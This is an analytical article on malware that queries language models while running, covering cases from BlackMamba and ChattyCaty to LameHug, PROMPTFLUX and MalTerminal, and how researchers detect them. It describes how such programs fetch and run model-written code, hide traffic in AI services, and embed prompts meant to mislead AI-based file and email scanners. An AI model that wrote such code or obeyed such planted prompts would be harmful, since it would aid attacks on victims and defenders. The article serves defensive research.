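# Malware that queries language models while it runs, 2023 to 2025

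## What it means for malware to query a language model

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, takes a written instruction (a prompt) and returns text, which may be working program code. Since 2023 security researchers, and more recently some attackers, have built malicious programs that send prompts to a language model while they run and then execute what it returns. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) called this "just-in-time" use of AI. Few cases are well documented, and most of those look like experiments.

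Most malware connected to AI was written with a model's help but does not need one to run. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two examples, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, from Russia-linked intrusions into Ukrainian organisations. A model apparently wrote filler code for both to disguise the malicious part; LONGSTREAM contains 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight-saving status. The February 2026 edition describes a third, COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange and was built with Lovable, a commercial AI service for building software.

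Some malware depends on a runtime query, which is a request it sends to a language model while it runs. If it could not get a response, it would lose some or all of its function. LameHug, an espionage program, would have no commands to run. PROMPTFLUX, which installs itself behind a decoy, could still start and copy itself but could not rewrite its own code.

Published definitions differ in scope. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* counts any malicious software whose core development or runtime behaviour depends on generative AI. *LABScon25 Replay*, a talk by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne, uses a narrower definition, covering malware that generates its malicious code at runtime, where older malware would carry that code inside it. Read strictly, this excludes a program that gets only decisions from a model, which Recorded Future's definition includes.

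The choice of definition affects how many samples count. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 collected 405 samples with any link to AI, including programs that only used a chatbot's name. Only 12 had appeared on the computers of customers of Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. Those 12 belonged to five families, and Unit 42 describes none of the five as querying a model while running. The largest family, the ransomware FunkSec, interested the analysts because its developer produced seven builds in six days, which suggested that a model had helped write the code. Unit 42 concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes." That conclusion fits the samples found on customers' computers, but it cannot be right about a program that fetches its instructions from a model. Unit 42's data from customers' computers also end in June 2025,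 the month Google's researchers identified both LameHug and PROMPTFLUX.

### From prompt to execution

The recorded cases follow much the same sequence. Someone starts the program, often by opening what looks like an ordinary application. The program already contains the address of a model and one or more hard-coded prompts, which are instructions that its author wrote in advance and the program sends unchanged. If the model is hosted on a provider's servers, the program usually also needs an API key, the secret string that identifies a registered user to the provider. The program combines these into a web request and waits for the answer.

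Requests to language models have a fairly standard format. *What We Do In The Shadow (AI)* (Gilvarg, 2025), a report for the internet company Akamai, lists the required parts as an API key, the name of the model, and the messages in the conversation so far. OpenAI introduced this format and other providers copied it, so a malware author can often switch providers with small changes.

The answer comes back as text, and the program passes it to something that can run it, such as the Windows command line, a script interpreter or a compiler. The prompts tend to specify code without commentary because a sentence of explanation would make the interpreter fail. Running the model's answer is also the weakest part of the design. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, LameHug "blindly" executes the commands it receives, so any faulty command from the model also runs on the victim's machine.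 The malware then sends whatever the commands collect to the attacker over a conventional command-and-control channel, the connection through which an operator directs malware and receives stolen data.

The prompts that malware sends to a language model can look harmless. HONESTCUE, which downloads and launches other malware, requests a short piece of code that fetches a file and runs it. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that someone who saw this prompt without its context would be unlikely to think it malicious. A safeguard that examines requests one at a time therefore has little evidence of misuse.

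### What the model does, and where it sits

Malware most commonly queries a language model to generate commands or code. LameHug obtains Windows commands for gathering system information and copying documents. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, contains prompts in place of the encryption routines found in other ransomware, according to SonicWall, a network-security company. The model writes a script for each stage of the attack, and the program runs the scripts in memory. HONESTCUE receives source code and compiles it immediately. MalTerminal, the oldest sample recovered from outside a laboratory demonstration, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to produce either ransomware or a reverse shell (a connection from the victim's computer back to the attacker), whichever its user selects.

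PROMPTFLUX is instead designed to have Gemini rewrite the malware's source code to disguise it. The malware then saves the new version so that it runs when the computer starts.

In a few cases the model chooses the malware's actions. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen. Gemini returns a tap or a swipe with coordinates, and the malware performs the gesture. CLOSEDQUORUM queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before it selects its next step (TechSpot, *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself*, 2026). A simpler program asks a model only whether the machine looks safe enough for it to install its payload. *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (SecuriTricks, 2026) summarises Unit 42's study of that sample. How far any of these programs count as AI agents, systems in which a model acts, receives the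 result and acts again, is a separate question.

Malware that uses a hosted model saves the attacker from having to run one, but the provider receives the requests and can cut them off. LameHug reaches its model through Hugging Face, a platform for openly available models, while PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE use Google's own service. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. Security Affairs notes more generally, in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, that this kind of malware becomes fragile once someone revokes its key.

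An attacker can avoid relying on a model provider by running the model on their own hardware. PromptLock uses gpt-oss:20b, an OpenAI model that anyone may download, through an interface compatible with Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own machine. No provider can then refuse a request or close an account, but the attacker must maintain a server that the malware can reach.

QUIETVAULT, which steals login credentials from software developers, passes a prompt to AI command-line programs already on the victim's computer and has them search for further secrets. Recorded Future notes that these programs may still send the request to a remote model. Malware could in principle bring its own model and run it on the victim's machine, but Recorded Future found no confirmed example in its survey, which extends to November 2025. One likely reason is that a model that can write usable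 code takes up gigabytes.

### Signatures, behaviour and code that changes

Security products recognise malware in two main ways. Signature detection looks for known patterns in files, such as a distinctive sequence of bytes. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does on the machine, such as encrypting hundreds of documents in a minute or switching off the antivirus.

Polymorphic code changes its form from copy to copy to evade signatures, while its function stays the same. Metamorphic code rewrites its whole body, including the part that does the rewriting. Virus writers had working polymorphic code by about 1990 and metamorphic code by about 2000, so neither technique depends on language models.

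Malware that queries a model at runtime can evade a signature without changing its own file. The PromptLock file may stay identical on every machine because it doesn't contain the harmful script when it is scanned. The model generates the script later, possibly in different words each time. HONESTCUE runs its second stage entirely in memory, leaving no payload on the disk to scan.

PROMPTFLUX is closer to older self-modifying malware, and Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred that its author was aiming at a metamorphic script. One variant instructs Gemini to rewrite the entire source every hour and to keep the prompt, the key and the regeneration logic in each new version. Older polymorphic viruses carried their mutation engines inside them, so analysts could take an engine apart to learn what it could produce. PROMPTFLUX uses a commercial service as its engine, and the file holds only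 a request to that service. This makes the rewriting less reliable, because a model may return code that does not run, whereas a conventional engine applies transformations that its designer chose to preserve the program's function.

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro argue that traditional signatures fail against code that a model generates at runtime, but that the keys and prompts are usually hardcoded in the file, which gives defenders something new to search for. Unit 42 argues that existing behavioural detection catches AI-enabled malware the same way it catches any other. The two positions are compatible, since malware that steals documents has to open and copy them whoever wrote its commands. But Unit 42 describes no case of a runtime query in its evidence from customers' machines, so its claim is a sensible expectation for this class of malware, but those data do not test it.

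### Programs that only look similar

Some malware contains prompts but never sends them to a model. FRUITSHELL is a publicly available reverse shell written in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language. It connects to a server the attacker chooses and lets the attacker run arbitrary commands, without using a model. Security companies increasingly use language models to assess suspicious files, and FRUITSHELL's hard-coded prompts are meant to get the file past these models. Recorded Future describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists it as observed in operations, meaning used against real targets.

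The same trick works in email. The Hacker News (2025) reported on phishing messages containing text that describes them as routine, low-risk business notices. The text is invisible to human recipients, but an AI scanner that processes the underlying code reads it.

Other programs use an AI company's servers only to carry messages. Microsoft (2025) found the SesameOp backdoor in July 2025 while investigating a network where intruders had been present for months, apparently for espionage. SesameOp contains an OpenAI API key and connects to an account that the attackers used. It reads the account's list of "Assistants", customised chatbots that developers can define through OpenAI's service, and finds the attackers' instructions in their text fields. One field indicates whether to wait or to collect a new command, and another identifies the message that contains the command. SesameOp fetches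 the message, deletes it from the account, decrypts it and runs the contents, then posts the encrypted result back for the operator to collect.

No language model processes or generates any text. Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the account together and confirmed that it had not interacted with any models or services beyond limited API calls. Connecting to OpenAI helped the attackers avoid notice because such connections look ordinary on many corporate networks.

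Gilvarg described malware that only imitates AI traffic. When its direct connection to a server fails, it contacts a web address on Tencent's cloud whose ending matches the standard path for chat requests to a language model. The request had no key, model name or messages, only an encoded string with details of the infected machine. Gilvarg had expected another program that fetches code from a model. For comparison, he looked at 151 such addresses in Akamai's customer data, and all received requests that resembled the usual format. The replies to the malware carried instructions for a conventional remote-access trojan, which can take screenshots, copy files and run commands. Gilvarg conceded that a model could in theory sit behind the address, but he concluded that the attackers had chosen the address as camouflage.

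The last borderline case is a data-stealing program that has calls to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo built in but gets nothing from the model. The integration does not work, and Unit 42 calls it "AI theater" in the study that SecuriTricks summarises. An analyst who searched only for model addresses and keys would group this program and SesameOp with LameHug. To tell them apart, the analyst would have to follow the reply and check whether the program uses it.

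### When each program was built, found and published

The order in which these programs were reported is a poor guide to when they were written. Recorded Future counts four "first-ever" announcements between July and November 2025. MalTerminal became public after LameHug and PromptLock, but it contains an OpenAI address that the company retired in early November 2023. SentinelOne researchers quoted by The Hacker News inferred from this that it was written before then. Most of the others have no public build date, and the gap between discovery and publication ranges from days to five months.

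| Program | Built | Found | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba and ChattyCaty | 2023, as demonstrations | Announced by their makers | 2023 |
| MalTerminal | Probably before November 2023 | During a search of VirusTotal, Google's repository of suspicious files | September 2025 |
| LameHug (Google's name: PROMPTSTEAL) | Not known | June 2025 | July 2025 |
| PROMPTFLUX | Not known | Early June 2025 | November 2025 |
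| PromptLock | 2025, for an academic paper | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| QUIETVAULT | Not known | August 2025 | August 2025; under Google's name in November 2025 |
| HONESTCUE | Not known | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| FRUITSHELL (no runtime query) | Not known | 2025 | November 2025 |
| SesameOp (no runtime query) | Not known | July 2025 | November 2025 |
| Akamai's trojan (no runtime query) | Earlier variants date from May and September 2025 | 2025 | November 2025 |

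## BlackMamba and ChattyCaty: the demonstrations of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and by mid-January 2023 two security researchers had described a malicious program that fetched its harmful code from one of the company's models. Over the next eighteen months, other researchers and one hobbyist produced at least six more programs that relied on a model while running. All were proofs of concept, and they included many of the designs that later samples used. Their makers repeatedly ran into two problems: the model's code often failed, and someone else owned the model.

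### ChattyCaty and the need to check the code

Eran Shimony and Omer Tsarfati, of the security company CyberArk, published first. *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* (2023) proposed a program that arrives with a Python interpreter (software that runs Python code) and very little that looks harmful. When the program needs a function, such as one that encrypts files, it requests the function from OpenAI's model, receives it as text and runs it. The model's content filters did not stop Shimony and Tsarfati from getting such code. By April they were calling the program ChattyCaty.

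Malware authors usually write and test their code in private and then deliver the finished product. Shimony and Tsarfati saw a weakness in this, because security software on the victim's machine can then examine plainly malicious code. If a model writes the code while the malware runs, there is little on the disk to find. To show how far the code could vary, they had the model rewrite one function to do the same job through different Windows calls. The requests were also cheap. *ChatGPT*, their conference talk of April 2023, priced 210 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text) at half a cent.

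The drawback is that the code reaches the victim untested. A conventional author finds bugs before releasing the malware, but ChattyCaty receives its code from a model that cannot run it. One of the examples in the January post was incomplete.

This matters for ransomware, for example, because its operators make money by selling victims a way to recover their files. They have nothing to sell if the encryption routine damages files beyond recovery, and a routine that crashes halfway may alert the victim for no gain. Shimony and Tsarfati therefore have the malware first try the new function on a test file whose contents are known and send the result to the attacker's server, which attempts to decrypt it. If decryption works, the server tells the malware to encrypt the real files. If it fails, the malware requests and tests new versions until one passes.

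The talk showed the system as three parts: a server, an agent on the victim's machine and a validator. According to Hack in the Box's *ChatGPT* (2023), the conference's summary of the talk, the modules are tested in an isolated environment before the malware loads them.

This kind of check catches crashes and also functions that run but don't do what the attacker wanted. Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as success for each function. Checking whether a file has been decrypted is unusually easy, while testing whether a program has hidden itself well is much harder. The speakers listed validation scenarios among their challenges, along with dependencies, the extra software libraries that generated code needs and a victim's computer may lack.

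Because of the check, ChattyCaty still needed a command-and-control server to approve its harmful code, although not to supply it. Defenders could look for the connection to that server as they would with any other malware. Shimony and Tsarfati wrote that malware of this kind could "easily evade security products", but they reported no detection test in their post.

### BlackMamba without a server

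Two months later, on 7 March, HYAS (2023) released BlackMamba, which works without the server. HYAS sells tools for detecting attackers' internet infrastructure, and Jeff Sims, then a principal security engineer there, wrote the program. BlackMamba looks harmless. Each time it starts, it requests a keylogger, which is code that records what the user types, from OpenAI's model and runs the returned code in memory. It then sends the captured passwords and card numbers to a channel on Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat service, where the attacker can collect them.

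Sims wanted to avoid the connection to an attacker's server that often gives malware away, and to vary the malicious code. BlackMamba contacts only OpenAI and Microsoft, and traffic to both is routine on many companies' networks. The model writes a new version of the keylogger each time the program starts, so a signature taken from one run may not match the next. eSecurity Planet's *BlackMamba PoC Malware Uses AI to Avoid Detection* quotes Sims as calling the malicious component "truly polymorphic". That description fits the keylogger but not the outer program, which does not change, so a defender who obtained a copy could still write a signature for it.

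HYAS accurately states in its announcement that no command-and-control (C2) infrastructure delivers or verifies the keylogger. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) also quotes the company's researchers as writing that BlackMamba works by "eliminating C2 communication". This overstates the change, because the stolen data still leaves the machine over a channel that the attacker controls, although Microsoft owns the computers at the other end.

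BlackMamba relies on OpenAI's API and Microsoft Teams instead of a server the attacker rents. An attacker can replace a rented server when someone shuts it down, but BlackMamba needs both a working API key and a working Teams channel, and either company can cut off its service without touching the victim's machine. The traffic is hard to block, though, since few businesses would cut off Teams to stop a keylogger.

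BlackMamba also lacks ChattyCaty's server for verifying code, so nobody outside the victim's machine can tell whether a given keylogger works. This was probably tolerable because keyloggers are short, common programs.

### The claim of zero alerts

BlackMamba became famous for a test in which HYAS ran it against an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, software that watches activity on a computer and reports suspicious behaviour to a central system. HYAS called the product "industry leading" but did not name it. Dark Reading reported that the test "often" produced zero alerts or detections, but did not say how many runs there were or what happened in the others. HYAS concluded from the test that malware like BlackMamba was "virtually undetectable by today's predictive security solutions".

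HYAS tested only one product, so its result cannot support a conclusion about all of them. Field Effect's *The brass tacks of AI and cybersecurity*, by a co-founder of a rival security company, raises the more basic question of whether HYAS also ran an ordinary, hand-written keylogger past the same product. If the product missed that one too, it did not recognise the keylogging method, and the language model made no difference to the result. The co-founder suspected this was the case but admitted that he had no evidence.

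He had other questions about the set-up, which HYAS had left undescribed:

- Some products switch off certain functions on a machine that is running a debugger, a tool for inspecting programs, because malware analysts and malware authors both use them.
- A trial licence, a cheaper tier or an out-of-date set of rules may leave out the function that would have raised the alarm.
- Part of the detection happens away from the computer, where analysts and software look for anomalies in the data that the product sends back. A tester who looks only at the screen would miss an alert raised there.
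- A product may treat a program differently when a user has deliberately started it with administrator rights.

Field Effect argues that there are only so many ways to record keystrokes on Windows, and that each leaves signs in the operating system while in use, however the surrounding code is rewritten. By this account, BlackMamba would evade a scan of files for known patterns, as older polymorphic malware did, but not a product that recognised its method of keylogging. Field Effect concedes that such a product is hard to build, partly because legitimate software sometimes uses the same methods, and says that file signatures therefore remain useful.

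Other specialists agreed that the individual techniques were old. SentinelOne's *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* points out that attackers had already hidden their traffic in services such as Dropbox and Amazon's cloud, and security companies had long dealt with polymorphic code and code that stays in memory. About a year later, Kosinski interviewed specialists at IBM for *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*. One of them, Ruben Boonen, whose job is to test clients' defences by breaking into their systems, did not think BlackMamba would have any success in that work.

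SentinelOne (2023) tried to settle the matter with a video, published on 16 March, in which its product detected and stopped a "BlackMamba-style" attack. Unlike BlackMamba, the program in the video did not query a language model while it ran. SentinelOne's staff had asked ChatGPT for the code by hand, pasted it into a script and packaged the script as an ordinary application, so the malicious code was in the file from the start. They also had the program delete the computer's backup copies, which ransomware commonly does and security products look for. The video shows that the product could stop malware that ChatGPT had helped to write, but nobody had seriously disputed that.

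All the parties had a commercial interest in the dispute. HYAS sells network-level protection and benefited from doubts about EDR, while SentinelOne and Field Effect sell software that monitors the computer itself. The critics still have the better case, because Field Effect's objections are valid regardless of its commercial interest and HYAS's claim was much broader than its test. The test supports only the conclusion that one product, in one unstated configuration, often failed to react to one keylogger.

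### Other demonstrations of 2023 and 2024

On 3 April 2023, Help Net Security's *Malware and machine learning* introduced LLMorpher, a virus written by a hobbyist known as SPTH, who had mailed it to the article's author. LLMorpher spreads between Python files on a computer. It stores its functions as English sentences and has OpenAI's GPT turn them into new code for every file it infects. SPTH called this "a new form of metamorphism". It went further than BlackMamba, in which only the keylogger changed.

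Two other projects let the model choose what to do as well as write the code. *LLM meets Malware*, written by the research group B42 Labs and published by Paganini (2023), describes a prototype that surveys the machine, stops if it seems to be running in an analyst's test environment, and otherwise plans an attack in the style of a known hacking group. The model handled broad tasks poorly but did well when the researchers broke the work into small, exact ones, so people still did much of the planning.

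Sims's own follow-up, EyeSpy, appeared in August, on the 2nd according to SecurityInfoWatch's *HYAS unveils EyeSpy Proof of Concept* (2023). EyeSpy checks which programs are running and has the model match them to screen, clipboard or microphone recording. In the demonstration, it waited for the user to open Zoom, the video-calling program, and then requested code to record sound. HYAS's *EyeSpy* (2023) explains that Sims could have let the model invent malicious behaviours, but that a fixed list gave more predictable results. HYAS deliberately did not develop the program into a usable weapon.

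EyeSpy handled faulty code more simply than ChattyCaty. When the code fails to compile or crashes, EyeSpy sends the error message back to the model and requests a corrected version, repeating this until the code runs without errors. This requires no server, but it is a weaker test because a program can run without errors and still record only silence.

The third quarter of 2023 also brought the clearest evidence of what it means to depend on a provider. Beckerich, Plein and Coronado (2023), in *RatGPT*, used ChatGPT as a relay between an infected computer and the attacker's server, so that the two never contacted each other directly. It worked, but only with difficulty:

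- In early July OpenAI switched off the web-browsing feature on which the first version relied. The researchers moved to third-party plugins, some of which then disappeared or stopped connecting.
- OpenAI limited the number of messages that a user could send to GPT-4. The malware spent six before it could accept its first command, and each later check for instructions cost another.
- Automated traffic kept triggering the tests that websites use to tell people from programs, and these became harder to get past.
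- The generated code sometimes lacked the functions it needed to carry out commands. In one early trial ChatGPT gave 47, 38, 39 and 21 as the tenth Fibonacci number, where the researchers expected 34.

OpenAI did not design most of these measures to stop malware. Companies change a commercial service's features, limit its use and block bots for their own reasons, and any of these changes can break a program that depends on the service.

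In 2024, academic researchers moved on to malware that rewrites itself repeatedly. *Metamorphic Malware Evolution* (2024) proposed engines that use a language model to change a program's code and then test the result. In *Synthetic Cancer* (2024), Zimmerman and Zollikofer built a simple worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer. GPT-4 rewrote the worm's code for each new copy and drafted the email that carried the copy to the next computer. They described the worm as a weekend project and withheld its code. They got it onto two machines but did not get it onto a third.

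With each generation the model rewrote the worm's prompts along with the rest of the worm, and errors built up. The authors estimated, without firm data, that about half of second rewrites failed, either because the code would not run or because it broke the safety limits they had set. Some copies dropped the restriction that the worm should answer only one email conversation and would have answered every one in the inbox, at which point the authors stopped the experiment. In other cases GPT-4 ended the chain. It renamed a variable "WORM" during one rewrite, then refused to rewrite that copy because it contained the word.

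Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* describes another laboratory worm, made public on 2 June 2026, that uses AI models to decide how to spread and to learn as it goes.

### What later samples bore out

HYAS predicted in March 2023 that attacks like BlackMamba would become more common, and in August that something like EyeSpy might appear "in the near future". For some time, there was little sign of either. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* reports that users of criminal forums thought ChatGPT was overrated for writing malware, and that the few examples shown were proofs of concept. IBM's researchers told Kosinski in 2024 that they had not yet found AI-generated malware in use.

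Real samples followed the demonstrations. MalTerminal probably dates from the same year as BlackMamba, and LameHug brought runtime queries into an espionage campaign by mid-2025. HONESTCUE compiles model-written code in memory, as EyeSpy had done two years earlier. In a 2025 conference talk, *The Apex Adversary*, Sims announced that the "first wave of AI-driven malware is here", but that wave consisted of only a handful of documented programs.

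The forecast of undetectable malware has been less accurate. Researchers have found and analyzed every program just named, in some cases with the help of the prompts and keys inside it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the list excludes any program that nobody detected. But it does show that generating code at runtime is not enough to keep malware hidden.

RatGPT's idea of sending commands through a trusted AI service reappeared in 2025 in SesameOp, whose operators dropped the model and used OpenAI's servers only to store messages. This removed the unreliable part of RatGPT while still hiding the commands in traffic to a trusted service. PROMPTFLUX took up the self-rewriting idea of LLMorpher and the 2024 worm. One variant includes an instruction to preserve the prompt in each new version, which addresses the problem that had troubled Zimmerman and Zollikofer. The checking step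 was less influential. LameHug runs whatever its model returns, though it requests short Windows commands, which a model is more likely to get right than an encryption routine.

Help Net Security predicted that OpenAI could stop LLMorpher by blocking its users, and Google later did much the same when it disabled the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. Help Net Security and B42 Labs also predicted that attackers would escape providers' control by building downloadable models into their malware. The means to do so now exist. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) reports that quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, lets effective models fit on an ordinary disk. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the victim's computing resources to host or call a model. By November 2025, however, Recorded Future had found no confirmed case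 of malware carrying its own model.

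## MalTerminal and the search for hidden keys and prompts

SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, found MalTerminal by searching for API keys and prompts rather than for malicious code. When a model writes the harmful code during the attack, as in BlackMamba, the file contains none of it beforehand. But a program that uses a hosted model normally needs an API key and a prompt, and its author usually writes both into the file. Alex Delamotte, Vitaly Kamluk and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro did the search and published the results in September 2025 as *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*.

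### The search for keys

Each provider's API keys follow a recognisable pattern. OpenAI's, for example, contain an identifier in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. SentinelLABS described these patterns in a rule written in YARA, a language malware analysts use to find files with particular contents. Delamotte (2025) writes in *LLM Malware In the Wild*, the abstract of her conference talk, that the rule covered keys for OpenAI and for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A malicious program's requests to a model look identical to legitimate ones, which she gives as a reason to examine files instead of network traffic.

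VirusTotal lets researchers run a new rule over files already in its collection, a procedure called a retrohunt. SentinelLABS ran its rule over a year of uploads. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro reported more than 7,000 matching files, which contained over 6,000 different keys.

Most of these files were harmless. Developers often write a key into a program and forget to remove it, and the key reaches VirusTotal when someone submits the program for scanning. There were nearly as many keys as files, which fits this explanation, because a malware family that circulated in hundreds of copies would tend to repeat the same key.

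A key is therefore poor evidence that a file is malicious. If 100 of the 7,000 files had been malware, for example, 69 of every 70 matches would still have been false alarms. A research team can tolerate that rate because the rule has reduced VirusTotal's vast collection to a few thousand files, which the team can sort further. But a company that blocked every program containing a key would mostly block legitimate software whose developers had carelessly left keys in it.

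The harmless matches are still a security problem, because an attacker who finds a leaked key can use it at the developer's expense. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a similar YARA search on VirusTotal that also covered Google's Gemini, and identifies exposed keys as one way attackers use models for free. Attackers can therefore find keys with the same kind of search that defenders use to find malware.

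### The search for prompts

SentinelLABS used the number of keys as one clue to which of the 7,000 files were malicious. According to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*, the researchers concentrated on files with several keys, since malware authors may include spares in case a provider cancels one. LameHug, for instance, contains several.

The researchers also searched programs for prompts. Prompts are written in ordinary language and have no fixed format, but many share recognisable features, such as an opening that assigns the model a role. The researchers extracted text with these features and had a lightweight language model score each prompt for malicious intent. A lightweight model makes sense when there are many prompts to score and a person will examine the worst ones anyway.

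A key shows that a program can probably reach a model, but not what the program is for. Analysts can often learn that from a prompt, because the author has to explain to the model what the code should do. Conventional malware rarely contains such an explanation, so analysts usually have to work out its purpose from its code.

The scoring step can wrongly flag a company that is testing its own defences, because the company's prompts may sound just like an attacker's. It can also miss a malicious program whose prompt sounds innocent, as HONESTCUE's does.

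### What MalTerminal does

The searches led SentinelLABS to a Windows program called MalTerminal.exe and a set of related Python scripts. MalTerminal.exe is also a Python script, packaged as an executable. It offers the user a choice between ransomware and a reverse shell, then sends a request to GPT-4, which writes the code for the chosen option.

Because a victim would not choose an attack from MalTerminal's menu, the attacker has to be at the keyboard or already have remote control of the machine. BlackMamba requested its keylogger without requiring a choice, so it could in principle have run unattended on a victim's computer. MalTerminal looks more like a tool for producing malware on demand, although it fits the definition of malware that generates its malicious code at runtime.

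Cyber Security News lists six scripts alongside the Windows program. Two of them, both named testAPI.py, are proofs of concept for generating malware, and a third, TestMal2.py, is an early version of MalTerminal. The Hacker News reports that some of the scripts do the same job as the Windows program and show the same menu.

The other three scripts are versions of a defensive tool called FalconShield. It checks a Python file for suspicious patterns, asks a GPT model whether the file is malicious and, if so, has the model write an analysis report. Security Affairs describes these scanners as brittle.

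The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal against a victim. They thought it might be a proof of concept or a red-team tool (software for penetration testers). The files fit this, since their names suggest testing and whoever assembled them was working on detection as well as attack, which is more typical of a student or a security professional than of a criminal. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a criminal might also want to check whether a model would recognise the malware.

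### When MalTerminal was written

The researchers dated MalTerminal to before November 2023 because it contained a chat completions endpoint that they say OpenAI deprecated early that month. An endpoint is a web address that accepts a particular type of request. A chat completions endpoint accepts a conversation and returns the model's next message.

OpenAI's records do not show that it retired this endpoint. *Deprecations* is meant to list every model and endpoint that OpenAI has withdrawn or plans to withdraw. Its only entry from early November 2023 concerns two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is not the model MalTerminal uses, and OpenAI kept both running until September 2024. The chat completions endpoint was still in service on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol through it.

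OpenAI did change its Python library, the code that Python programs can use to reach its models, on 6 November 2023. Microsoft's *Migrating to the OpenAI Python API library 1.x* explains that a standard installation fetched version 1 from that day. The new version renamed the command for a chat request, so older programs needed updating. MalTerminal is a Python program, and the researchers probably meant that it used the old command.

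If so, the clue supports a date before November 2023 but cannot establish one. Microsoft's guide tells developers how to reinstall the old library, and people went on using the old command for a long time:

- In *Error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer had version 1.54.4 of the library but was still using the old command with GPT-4. Going back to version 0.27.0 seemed to make it work.
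- Another thread, *Getting API error while running a project. details mentioned*, contains the old command in a program that uses GPT-4o mini, a model that OpenAI did not release until 2024.

MalTerminal's author could likewise have copied an old example in 2024 or later.

The earliest possible date is easier to fix, because MalTerminal relies on GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, developers began requesting access to the GPT-4 API in March 2023, and in July the company opened it to all existing API customers with a record of successful payments. The author therefore wrote MalTerminal no earlier than March 2023, and probably before November 2023. The date someone first uploaded it to VirusTotal would set a firm latest date.

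### "Earliest known" and "first"

SentinelLABS described MalTerminal as "potentially the earliest known LLM-enabled malware". SC Media's *Novel malware taps GPT4 for ransomware creation* made the stronger claim that it was the first such malware. That is false if demonstrations count, because Shimony and Tsarfati described ChattyCaty in January 2023, two months before developers could request access to GPT-4, which MalTerminal uses.

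MalTerminal is considered the oldest program of its kind that researchers found themselves, rather than one its makers announced. That ranking depends on where they looked. The key search covered a year of uploads, so it could have missed an older program uploaded only in 2023. The rule in Delamotte's abstract also covered only two providers. A wider search could find an earlier sample, which would not mean that SentinelLABS had made an error.

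Sources also differ on how new the find was. The Hacker News calls the Windows program "previously reported", while Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro include it among "previously unknown samples". Both descriptions could be accurate if the file had been on VirusTotal for some time before anyone noticed that it used a language model.

### What else the searches found

The prompt search also uncovered other tools. SentinelLABS, as quoted by Security Affairs, mentions programs that generate shellcode (small pieces of machine code that attackers run after exploiting a flaw), prompts for breaking into networks with AI agents, and "a multitude of WormGPT copycats". WormGPT was a chatbot marketed to criminals in 2023 as free of the usual restrictions.

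Security Affairs lists several more:

- an agent that searches for information about people, which most commercial providers' rules forbid
- a tool that has a model navigate websites, possibly to get past checks for automated visitors
- a tool that tries to extract sensitive information from what a model learned in training
- tools that find security flaws in code, and others that insert them
- an assistant for Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system popular with penetration testers
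- a program that has a model interpret and operate a phone's screen

Many of these have legitimate uses. Software companies routinely look for flaws in code, and a tool that inserts flaws could produce exercises for students or test cases for a scanner. Most also appear to run on the user's own computer, so they do not count as malware that queries a model on a victim's machine. The phone program resembles part of the Android backdoor PROMPTSPY, but a company that tests mobile apps might want the same function.

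Delamotte had claimed more in the abstract, writing that the key search had found "fully-weaponised binaries and scripts" and mentioning multiple malware families that used commercial models for tasks such as writing phishing emails and choosing victims. In the published report, SentinelLABS concluded that the use of such malware was "still limited and largely experimental". That conclusion is more reliable than the abstract because it fits the one new sample described in detail. Nobody is known to have used MalTerminal in an attack, and the two better-known cases that SentinelLABS cites, LameHug and PromptLock, had already been discovered without its search.

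### Adaptable and brittle

SentinelLABS saw "adaptability and potential brittleness" in this kind of malware, according to OffSeq's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, a security threat database entry that summarizes the SentinelLABS report. Both qualities arise because the program gets its harmful code from a language model. That code can vary from run to run, but the program fails if the model doesn't return a usable answer.

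MalTerminal illustrates brittleness much better than adaptability. GPT-4 may word the code differently each time, but the operator can only choose between ransomware and a reverse shell. The accounts of MalTerminal don't describe it collecting information about the target computer and including it in its requests. It would have to do this to adapt to the target's environment, as Cyber Security News writes that malware of this kind can. If OpenAI cancelled the malware's key, neither option would work until someone supplied another key.

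Cancelling a key does less harm to an attacker who can easily get a new one. Intezer points out that Hugging Face, which LameHug uses, has a free tier that requires no credit card. An attacker with several free accounts may be little affected by losing one. Cancellation is more disruptive when the key is inside copies of the malware already on victims' computers and the attacker cannot update them.

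### What the searches miss

The searches work because malware developers left keys and prompts where an analyst could read them. SentinelLABS expected attackers to adapt, and Delamotte wrote in the abstract that the team would release its YARA rules. Publishing the rules helps defenders repeat the search, but also lets malware developers check their files against the rules.

Some programs already work in ways that at least one of the searches would miss:

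| Design | Search for keys | Search for prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains a key and an openly malicious prompt (MalTerminal) | Can find it | Can find it |
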